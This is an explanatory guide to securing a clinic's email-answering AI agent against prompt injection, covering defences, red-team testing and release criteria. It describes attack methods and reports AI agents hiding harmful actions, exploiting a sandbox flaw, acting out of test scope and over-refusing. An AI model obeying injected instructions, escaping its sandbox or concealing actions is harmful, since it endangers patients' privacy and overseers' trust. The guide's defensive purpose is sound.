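Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from documents or tools has no authority. The clinic benefits from this training only if its software passes each email to the model as data. If the software passes an email as the user's message, the model will treat a stranger's instructions as the user's.

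Ranking instructions helps most when two of them conflict. It helps less when a patient writes "please refund the second charge", because the clinic wants the agent to act on that request even though it comes from an untrusted source. Training can also go too far and make the model refuse harmless requests.

Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the genuine task after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Both techniques add little overhead and work with existing models.

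A filter is usually a smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Suppose a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails. It would wrongly flag about four of the clinic's 400 free-text emails a day, or 120 a month. If flagged emails go to staff, that is a tolerable amount of extra reading. The 90% figure is less dependable, because suppliers usually measure it on known attacks.

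### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used such attacks on 12 published defences. Some of these protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model.

In the automated attacks, the attacker repeatedly writes a batch of texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. One version uses the model's internal values to choose better words, another trains a language model to write attacks, and a third has a language model alter earlier attempts. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

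Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The results for prompt injection include:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark the text or repeat the task | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
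| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless task and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate was as low as 1% for the techniques in the first row and 2% for MetaSecAlign. A clinic that tested only with known attacks would have considered these defences nearly perfect. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

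These rates don't mean that 95% of hostile emails would work, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts. Against the filters, they could also see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who writes to the clinic sees only its replies, but if the filter's developer has published it, he can practise on his own copy until he finds an email that works, then send that to the clinic. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

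Laboratories have since begun to train models against attackers of this kind. OpenAI built an automated attacker that tests each attack on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. It then trains new models on the attacks that succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's attacker, but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content, as they do for the clinic's agent.

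Other researchers have stopped relying on the model to resist malicious instructions and instead design systems that restrict which actions untrusted text can trigger. None of the 12 defences in the study works this way.

### Patterns that restrict a deceived model

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

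| Pattern | How it works | Example at the clinic | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | An email leads to "send parking directions" | Trigger any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Read the charges, then draft a reply | Change what the reply contains |
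| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a limited answer | "Is this letter an invoice?" | Falsify the answer about his own letter |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | The second model extracts a visit date | Supply a false date |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The program compares the March charges | Change the data that the program handles |
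| Context minimisation | The software removes the request before the model writes the answer | The model drafts from the list of charges alone | Influence which query ran |

One of their case studies is an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. With a fixed plan, a hostile email can't make the assistant forward the inbox, but it can still affect the recipient and content of a planned message. In a dual design, the quarantined model can also write a tampered draft, which may hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on screen, so that even a careful person would approve it. The clinic's software should delete such characters from every reply.

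Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the assistant's user is honest, since nobody gains by attacking their own mailbox. The clinic can't assume the same of people who write to it. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the agent reads a patient's email, it should be able to do only what that patient could do on the clinic's website. The patient could see his own appointments there, but not Ana's.

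### Separating the plan from the data in CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the dual design with a program and a record of where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Adapted to the clinic, a billing email would go through these steps:

1. The clinic's software classifies the email as a billing question and selects a request that the clinic has written in advance. The planning model sees only this request, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
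2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a second model, which has no tools and can return only a month.
3. The interpreter stores the month with tags that record its source and who may read it. The planning model never sees the value.
4. Before every tool call, a policy written in code checks the call, its parameters and their tags, and then allows or refuses it.

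If the hidden text takes over the second model, the worst that model can do is return the wrong month. The agent may then tell the patient that there was no double charge, but it won't look up Ana, because the program has no such step.

Each policy checks a single tool call as it happens, so a rule about the whole task, such as "every refund request ends in a refund or a handover to staff", is hard to express. CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It converts the program into a map of all the states it could pass through, and a model checker searches every path for one that breaks a rule. If the checker finds such a path, the planning model receives it as an example and tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so Nikolaou and colleagues accept that the check may reject some safe programs.

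### A flow check with labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information-flow control to decide which tool calls to allow. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists the permitted readers.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label in each respect. It is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and its readers are the people who may read every part. Suppose the hostile email has succeeded so far, and the agent has used Ana's record to draft a reply:

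| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile email | Untrusted | Its sender, staff |
| Ana Ortega's record (confidential) | Trusted | Ana, staff |
| Draft reply | Untrusted | Staff |

With the symbol ⊔ for combining labels, the calculation is:

(U, {sender, staff}) ⊔ (T, {Ana, staff}) = (U, {staff})

The agent now asks to send the draft to the outside address. The software applies two rules:

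- An action with consequences needs a trusted label. The draft is untrusted, so the call fails.
- Every recipient must be a permitted reader. Only staff may read the draft, so the call fails again.

The software blocks the reply and reports an error to the agent, which can go back to the billing question. The check doesn't use a model, so better wording wouldn't have helped the attacker.

Suppose Ana asks when her appointment is. Ana and staff may read both her email and her record, so they may also read the agent's draft reply. Sending it to her passes the rule on readers but fails the rule on trust, because her email, like all others, is untrusted. If the clinic enforced both rules, the agent could never answer an email by itself. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts either rule for tools that send data. Ana then gets her answer,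 while the hostile reply stays blocked because it fails both rules. A refund must pass the rule on trust because it changes the accounts, so a clerk has to approve it.

A simple version of this system soon becomes useless, because it labels everything untrusted after the agent reads one email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables. The planning model sees only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. To get information about the contents, it can send an isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email mentions a charge. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence, and the clinic can decide which actions may depend on that answer.

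### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The security therefore comes from the checks, and the variables help the agent to finish more of its work despite them. The share of tasks completed without an attack was:

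| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types of task, completion fell from 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o often used the variables badly, and most of these tasks would have passed the checks anyway. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. The drop may be smaller with current models, but many banking tasks failed by design because they asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid.

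The score of zero also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field the benchmark's attacks use. The clinic doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose, so it should mark as untrusted everything an outsider can write.

Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of label checks, because an unprotected agent completes more tasks only if nobody insists on approving its actions, and in practice people do. They count the approvals each agent needs and find that even simple label checks reduce the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion, since staff review only the calls that fail a check.

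The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, also takes the rules into account when it plans. Compared with FIDES, it completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. Some of this reduction comes from asking a person to endorse a text once. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

Endorsement has a serious weakness for the clinic because once a clerk endorses an email, the agent trusts all of it, including text she couldn't see. The screen should show her exactly the text the model will read. Even then, a mistaken endorsement would authorise every action the email requests, so endorsement should never replace approval of a refund.

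### Leaks without any hostile instruction

Some attackers can get data from an agent without injecting a command. Shim and colleagues designed three such attacks. In the first, the attacker shares a document and asks the agent to fill in its part, so the disclosure looks like teamwork. In the second, the attacker mixes true and invented facts about someone, asks the agent to delete the errors, and learns the true facts from what remains. In the third, the attacker emails a harmless request and puts the request for details on a shared page.

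They tried these attacks on an agent whose prompt contained a strict procedure for checking identity and consent. The agent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items to the shared document, 75.6% through the deletions and 43.8% through the split request. The procedure applied only when the model recognised a request for information, and the attacks avoided looking like one.

FlowSeal, a defence against malicious instructions, intercepts every outgoing tool call in code. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares those records with the outgoing text and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Leak rates fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. Without the interceptor, but with the rest of the defence in place, malicious instructions in the shared document still caused 28.4% of the items to leak, so much of the protection comes from the interceptor.

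FlowSeal's usefulness score comes from tasks that needed no sensitive data. When the person concerned was willing to consent, FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, mostly because the agent asked for consent less often. Replies to Ana about her own appointment would be unaffected, since the system always allows messages to the person who owns the data. But the agent might often fail to send her employer a confirmation of attendance, and staff would then have to send it.

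Shim and colleagues leave out prompt injection and poisoned tool descriptions. None of their attacks targets FlowSeal's checking model, so its low leak rates are provisional by the standard of Nasr and colleagues. Costa and colleagues place FIDES's policy check in ordinary code, although Shim and colleagues describe FIDES as leaving enforcement to the language model.

### What the guarantees leave out

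Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, who work for a security company, list several gaps in CaMeL, and the other designs have similar ones:

| System | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text can't change the plan, and every tool call meets its policy | Misleading text, hostile requests from the user, leaks through timing, errors or repeated calls | 67% on AgentDojo |
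| FIDES | No tool call breaks the label rules | False text, indirect leaks, wrong labels, mistakes by users | 50% on AgentDojo, averaged over four types of task |
| FlowSeal | Protected data don't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model errs | Prompt injection, poisoned tools, errors by the checking model | 72.4% of tasks without sensitive data |

False text is the most common of these gaps. A hostile email can make an isolated model write an empty or misleading summary, and the flow check won't block that summary if the recipient is allowed to read it. The clinic can reduce this risk by using its own database to fill in the amounts and dates in replies.

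A side channel reveals information through an agent's behaviour instead of its words. Suppose the agent sends "we can't help with that" at once when a name is unknown, but takes ten seconds when it finds a record. The former husband could learn from the delay alone that Ana is a patient. FIDES doesn't cover this, because it controls direct flows of data and not what an observer infers from the order or timing of actions. Tallam and Miller suggest fixed response times and limits on loops whose length depends on a secret. At the clinic, sending all replies in batches every 15 minutes would hide most timing differences.

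Labels don't prevent ordinary mistakes either. In one of the FIDES tests, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. It changed the password because an amount was high, without reading the payment's description. Since it had used only trusted data, it broke no rule. Similarly, if a clerk asks the agent to send Ana's results to the wrong doctor, the system may well allow it because the request comes from a trusted user.

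Costa and colleagues treat queries to the model as harmless, so their checks also don't limit what data reaches the model company through prompts. The clinic has to control that flow by putting less data in the prompts.

### Sandboxes, outgoing connections and third-party tools

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only the files and connections it needs. It matters most for an agent that writes and runs its own code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that analyses databases, and find that it doesn't make the agent less useful. A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing the actions it is allowed to take. If the sandbox permits email, a deceived agent can still use it to send data.

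The clinic's agent needs to connect only to the mailbox, the patient records, the payment system and the model company. A proxy can block all other connections. The proxy should also handle the lookups that turn domain names into network addresses, because an attacker can put stolen data in the domain name being looked up. EchoLeak showed that data can also leave from the computer that displays a draft, so the approval screen should show plain text and load no images.

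An agent that browses the web can't work with such a short list. OpenAI has a safeguard for such agents, meant only to stop them from quietly leaking a user's data through the web addresses they open. The company says it doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop a site from manipulating the user. The clinic's agent doesn't need the web, so blocking web access is simpler.

Third-party tools need checks of their own, because FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Before connecting one, the clinic should:

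- Find out who publishes the tool and who can release updates.
- Have someone read its description and, where possible, its code.
- Record the approved version and a digital fingerprint of the description, and disconnect the tool if either changes.
- Run it in its own sandbox, with a key that opens nothing else.
- Try it on invented patients and inspect everything it sends.

The description of a tool on the supplier's server can change between connections, so reading it once isn't enough. A fingerprint of the description reveals a change but not whether it is harmful, so a person has to read the new text. A clinic with five tools can manage this, but one with 200 would probably approve updates without reading them, which is a good reason to have few tools.

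### Whether better models could solve the problem

SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. But David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects prompt injection to remain a risk that organisations manage through design, and warns against any product that claims to stop it. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests the task may not suit a language model.

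OpenAI also doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, which it compares to scams against people. But it is much more hopeful about training. It expects automated attackers, better models and other safeguards to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, until users can trust an agent as they would a careful colleague. Shim and colleagues go further and leave prompt injection out of their work, partly because OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as a model from four months earlier.

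The practical disagreement is over how much an organisation may let an agent do based on a low failure rate. A rate of 0.05% is one failure in 2,000 attacks. If attempts were independent, someone who sent 2,000 different attacks would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and emails cost almost nothing to send. The same rate would be excellent for a random fault, but an attacker can keep trying until one attack succeeds.

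Consistent with this, OpenAI itself advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, give it specific tasks and check its confirmation requests. David C's view is the safer basis for designing an agent with access to health records. The clinic may give up some convenience unnecessarily by following it, but that is less harmful than patients losing their privacy because the clinic trusted the model. Better models are still worth having because they leave fewer attacks for the other defences to stop.

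### Choosing defences by consequence

For each action, the clinic can ask what would happen if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted:

| Action of a deceived agent | Worst likely result | Defences to require |
|---|---|---|
| Sends wrong parking directions | A late patient | A well-trained model and fixed templates |
| Sends a patient's data to that patient's own address | Disclosure if someone else can open the mailbox | A short list of fields, a flow check, no appointment times in emails |
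| Refunds a charge | A loss up to the daily limit | Fixed rules in the payment system, and approval at first |
| Sends one patient's data to another person | Lasting harm to the patient | Access to one record at a time, a flow check, restricted recipients |
| Exports the whole database | Harm to 40,000 people | No tool or key that can do it |

The clinic can rely on training, marking and filters alone only where it could accept the worst result. Otherwise, it needs at least one restriction that holds whatever the attacker writes, and preferably two that don't share a weakness. For example, a flow check and a list of permitted recipients both fail if they take addresses from the same patient file and someone has altered that file. Requiring a phone call before anyone changes an address would protect both.

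Malicious instructions can cause harm without any forbidden flow of data. If an agent follows hostile text and misfiles other patients' urgent messages, the data's labels stay the same and nothing leaves the clinic, so staff still have to read every folder promptly.

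## Testing resistance to attack and deciding whether to release

An attack test shows whether the agent, as the clinic has actually built it, withstands people who are trying to break it. The clinic can then decide which powers to switch on. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the outcomes that must not happen.
2. Build a copy of the whole system with invented patients.
3. Cut the copy off from live systems and the internet.
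4. Measure how well the agent handles ordinary mail.
5. Run known attacks.
6. Have software and people write new attacks and revise the ones that fail.
7. Repair what broke, then test again.

### Preparing the test

A forbidden outcome should be an event that software can detect. The clinic's list might be:

- One patient's data reach someone who is not entitled to them, whether in a reply, a refund reference or a calendar invitation.
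- Money goes anywhere except to the card that paid.
- The agent changes the appointment or record of a patient who didn't write.
- An urgent message disappears from the list that staff read.
- The agent's software exports records in bulk.

After every run, a script compares the databases with their earlier state and lists everything that left the system. The fourth outcome is easy to forget because no data leave the clinic. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a similar scenario in a public competition. A marketing email tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

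The test copy needs the same model version, instructions, tools, filters and memory settings as the live system. A few thousand invented patients are enough if they include awkward cases, such as relatives who share an email address and two people with the same name.

The copy's only outside connection should be to the model company. Before the first attack, someone should try to reach the internet and the live database from inside the copy and confirm that both attempts fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A sandbox can also have flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model exploited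 one during external testing and read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but the clinic should still keep its test logs on a machine that the agent can't reach.

The clinic uses the agent's accuracy on the ordinary emails as a baseline. Suppose the agent handles 440 of 500 correctly, or 88%. If a later repair stops every attack but lowers accuracy to 40%, the clinic has made the agent safe mainly by making it too unreliable to use.

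### Attacking, repairing and attacking again

Testers run known attacks first because these take little effort and reveal glaring mistakes. The adaptive attacks need testers who didn't build the agent but know how its defences work, since a real attacker may learn this too. Two testers with an automated attack tool and five working days would be a reasonable start for a clinic.

The testers should attack the whole deployment through the mailbox. Xu and colleagues observe that most research still concentrates on the language model, which is only one component of an agent. Even the model's own resistance depends on how it is connected. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 for resisting injection through connectors, which are ready-made links to other services, but 0.910 through function calls, which the clinic's agent uses.

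The log should record how far each attack got. Suppose that in 24 of 300 attacks the model sends a query for another patient's record, and the query tool blocks it every time. No forbidden outcome has occurred, but the model followed the attacker's instructions in 8% of cases, and only a single rule in the query tool prevented harm. The clinic should test that rule harder and add a second one in case it fails. It can also repeat some attacks with the filter switched off to measure how much the filter contributes.

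Retesting means running each old attack several times, because an attack that still works can fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing once, but only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. Testers should also write new attacks on the same weakness, because a repair may block only the old wording.

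### How AgentDojo keeps score

*AgentDojo* is a convenient source of known attacks, and its scoring method is worth copying. Each scenario combines a legitimate task with a malicious one. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill also contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed each task.

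These figures have to be read together. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without an attack and 60 under attack, and the attacker's goal is met in five. The attack success rate is only 5%, but the hostile text also made the agent fail at least 15 tasks in which the attacker's goal was not met. At the clinic, these failures might be patients' questions that went unanswered.

AgentDojo's standard attacks become outdated quickly because they are public and their wording is fixed. Developers can train models to resist them and tune filters to catch them, so scores improve faster than resistance to new attacks. The framework is still useful because testers can replace the attacks and add tasks.

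*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using some office tasks and tried them on others held back for testing. The strongest standard attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked on travel, Slack and banking tasks, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

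CAISI then looked at five malicious tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57% but varied widely between tasks. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. The model is long out of date, so these percentages don't describe current agents. The method still applies, and the clinic should report a separate rate for each forbidden outcome, because in an average, many failed attempts to change parking directions would offset a few successful thefts of health data.

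### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a clinic or a government laboratory could hire. Gray Swan, a security company, has run the largest, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. In one successful attack, a user persuaded an assistant to open and disclose another patient's medical records. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. This is a concern for agents that read emails from strangers.

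The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt, the attacks made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. With ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a newer competition, limited to indirect injection, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants successfully attacked every model at least once, and that more capable models were not always safer.

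In most scenarios, these rates count an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those. For the clinic, a disclosure is just as harmful if the agent admits to it afterwards, so the 16% figure is more relevant. However, unlike a stranger who emails the clinic, participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for.

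In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A clinic that can obtain only a few outside attacks should therefore ask for ones that have beaten strong models. One participant submitted all 63 versions of a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. The template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

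### Scores of current models

AI developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Claude cards give the most detail on prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report results for two earlier models at different numbers of attempts, and Digital Applied (2026) gives the coding result for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for its newer models.

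PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, the newest comparison across companies, plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It includes Google's Gemini 4.

| Model | Test and source | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Each attempt counted separately | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan (The Decoder) | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
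| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding (VentureBeat) | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen (VentureBeat) | 200 attempts, without and with added safeguards | 78.6% and 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks (Digital Applied) | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection test (The Decoder) | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, in Anthropic's own software (The Decoder) | 129 scenarios | 0% |
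| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test (Cross) | Developer's own test | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach (PromptArmor) | Five runs, medium effort | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | Same | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | Same | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | Same | 10.0% |

The results in this table can't be used to rank the models, because the tests differ in their attacks, the number of attempts, the safeguards, the kind of work and the definition of success. Claude Opus 4.5 scores between 0.5% and 63%, depending on who chose the attacks and how many attempts they had. Opus 5 scores 0% and 2.0% in the table and 10.0% in FrontierBreach. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's own test, but on 33.3% in FrontierBreach.

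The attack success rate also depends on how it is counted. The 62,000 successes in the 2025 competition are about 3.4% of all attempts, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions.

Comparisons within one test are more informative. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and FrontierBreach supports this, with 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra against 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Small differences are less reliable. With margins of error, PromptArmor's results range from 3.8% to 11.4% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.8% to 14.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the test hardly separates them. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises how often its attacks succeed, while developers benefit from low numbers.

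A good overall score can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular buyer. Anthropic's system card calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the outside injection test, but also reports that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An email that begins "I am writing on my wife's behalf, and she has agreed" makes such a claim. The clinic can use published scores to exclude poor models, but it has to test the remaining candidates in its own system.

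### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

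A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts:

| Independent attempts without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By this calculation, Opus 5's clean result in 129 browsing scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

If each attempt has a true success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The clinic could pass its test with no successful attacks in 300 attempts, and someone who sends 100 emails would still be more likely than not to succeed.

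Real attempts aren't independent, however. If they were, Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate of 4.7% per attempt would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others, so the average rate for one attempt is a poor predictor of the rate after many.

The testers' own attempts are related too. If they reword each of 30 attack templates ten times, and all versions of a template tend to fail together, they have closer to 30 independent attempts than 300. The upper bound is then nearly 10%.

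The estimate is unreliable against an adaptive attacker because it assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, and an adaptive attacker looks for one that doesn't. In CAISI's experiment, running the standard attack thousands of times would have given a precise estimate of about 11%, but a new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The clinic should therefore state who attacked and how, in words such as "no success in 300 attempts over five days by two testers who knew the design". A manager who reads only "below 1%" will probably assume that the figure holds for any attack.

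The clinic can also limit the number of attempts. If the software sends a patient's emails to staff after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 5% chance of success, instead of 63% with 100 attempts. This works better for a clinic's agent than for a public chatbot, because the agent answers only addresses on patients' records and an attacker can't easily register as 20 patients.

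### How a test can mislead

Test tasks may be unrealistic. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them, and Dziemian and colleagues limited attackers and agents to a single turn, so they couldn't study attackers who build trust over several emails. The clinic's testers should include such attacks, with polite emails spread over a week. The ordinary test emails should have the spelling mistakes, long quoted threads and mixed languages of real mail, but shouldn't copy any patient's message.

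Automatic graders also make mistakes. *Gray Swan*, a company profile, notes that Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading problems in the benchmark built from the 2025 competition. Participants in that competition could appeal automatic verdicts to human experts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had five models review every apparent success and counted it only if at least four agreed. This removes false alarms but can't recover attacks that the first grader missed, so it can only lower the measured success rate.

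Dziemian and colleagues mostly used code to check what the agent did and a language model to judge what it wrote. The clinic can do the same, using code to compare patient numbers and payments exactly. A person can then read every apparently successful attack and a random sample of the apparently failed ones. If a sample of 100 contains two missed disclosures, the remaining runs probably contain more, and someone should read them all.

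A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that such awareness limits what its alignment evaluations can establish. The clinic can remove obvious clues, such as patients named "Test 7" or a database with no history. It can also let the agent draft answers to real mail for a few weeks, with no power to send or change anything, and check whether it behaves as it did in the test. These drafts involve real patients' data, so the clinic must finish its impact assessment first. Neither step can prove that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, which is another reason to prefer limits enforced by ordinary software.

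Finally, an agent can look secure because it refuses to do anything. Reco, a security vendor, found that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores in its attack tests, although Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. An empty response stops an attack, but if the hostile text was hidden in a letter forwarded by an honest patient, the patient gets no answer. Anthropic acknowledges in the Fable 5.1 card that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses, mainly because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. It also reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones.

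Shim and colleagues deal with this by minimising disclosure while requiring a minimum level of usefulness, since a system that blocks everything would otherwise score perfectly. The clinic should set such a minimum before testing. Its tests should also include honest emails that resemble attacks, such as "Please ignore my previous message and cancel Thursday instead." If the agent treats this as an injection, it won't cancel the patient's appointment.

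### The clinic's release decision

The clinic should set its conditions before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to adjust them. They might look like this:

| Outcome under attack | Condition for release | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's data reach an unauthorised person | Must never happen | None acceptable |
| The agent exports records in bulk | Must never happen | None acceptable |
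| Money goes to a card that didn't pay | Must never happen | None acceptable |
| An urgent message disappears from the staff's list | Must never happen | None acceptable |
| A refund goes to the right card but the clinic didn't owe it | At most 1% of attempts | €500 a day, which a clerk checks each morning |
| A reply gives wrong opening hours or directions | At most 2% of attempts | A wasted journey |

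The clinic adds a condition for ordinary mail: the agent must handle at least 80% of it correctly.

Even if every test attack fails, a later one could still succeed. For the first four outcomes, the clinic therefore also requires a fixed rule in ordinary software, and someone other than the rule's programmer must have read the code. For example, if the agent has no permission to delete messages, hide them or mark them as read, a hostile email can't make it do any of these to an urgent message. If even one attack gets past any of these rules, the clinic doesn't release the agent until it has repaired the fault and tested again.

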